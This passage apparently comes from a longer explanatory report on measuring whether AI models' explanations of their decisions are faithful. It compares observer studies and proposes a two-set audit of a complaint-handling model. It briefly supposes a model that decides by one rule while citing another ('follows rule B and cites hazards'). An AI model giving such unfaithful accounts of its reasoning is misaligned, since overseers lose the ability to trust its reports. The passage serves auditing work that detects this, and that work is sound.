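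Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. When the input is a list of about ten features, an explanation that names two of them is close to a usable rule. In a conversation, the cause might be a pair of names in a 50-line script, and the model could mention thousands of other details instead.

The baseline also differs. An observer of CHIVE's conversations reads a claim that names both the edit and the behaviour it might change, so the baseline already includes much of what a good explanation would add, which is a possible cause. An observer of the patient records sees which features changed but is not told which behaviour they might affect.

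The observer's strength probably matters less here. Weaker observers gained more in Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, but even the weakest observer in Karvonen and colleagues' study gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

The choice of inputs may matter a great deal. On neighbouring patient records, an explanation can score well by getting the usual pattern right. CHIVE's false claims concern plausible causes that turned out not to matter, so an explanation that lists every sensible factor would mislead the observer. No experiment has yet given the same observers the same explanations with both kinds of input, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes to the conflict.

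For the complaint model, the company should therefore use two sets of follow-up messages and report the scores separately. One should be a random sample of its mail, to test whether the explanations help staff predict everyday decisions. The other should contain messages on which the stated rule and its rivals disagree, to test whether the explanations are true. If the model follows rule B and cites hazards, the first score could be excellent and the second negative. For both sets, the company should also try an unrelated model's explanations of the same decisions. If those work equally well, the staff have learned nothing specific from the audited model's explanations about how it decides.
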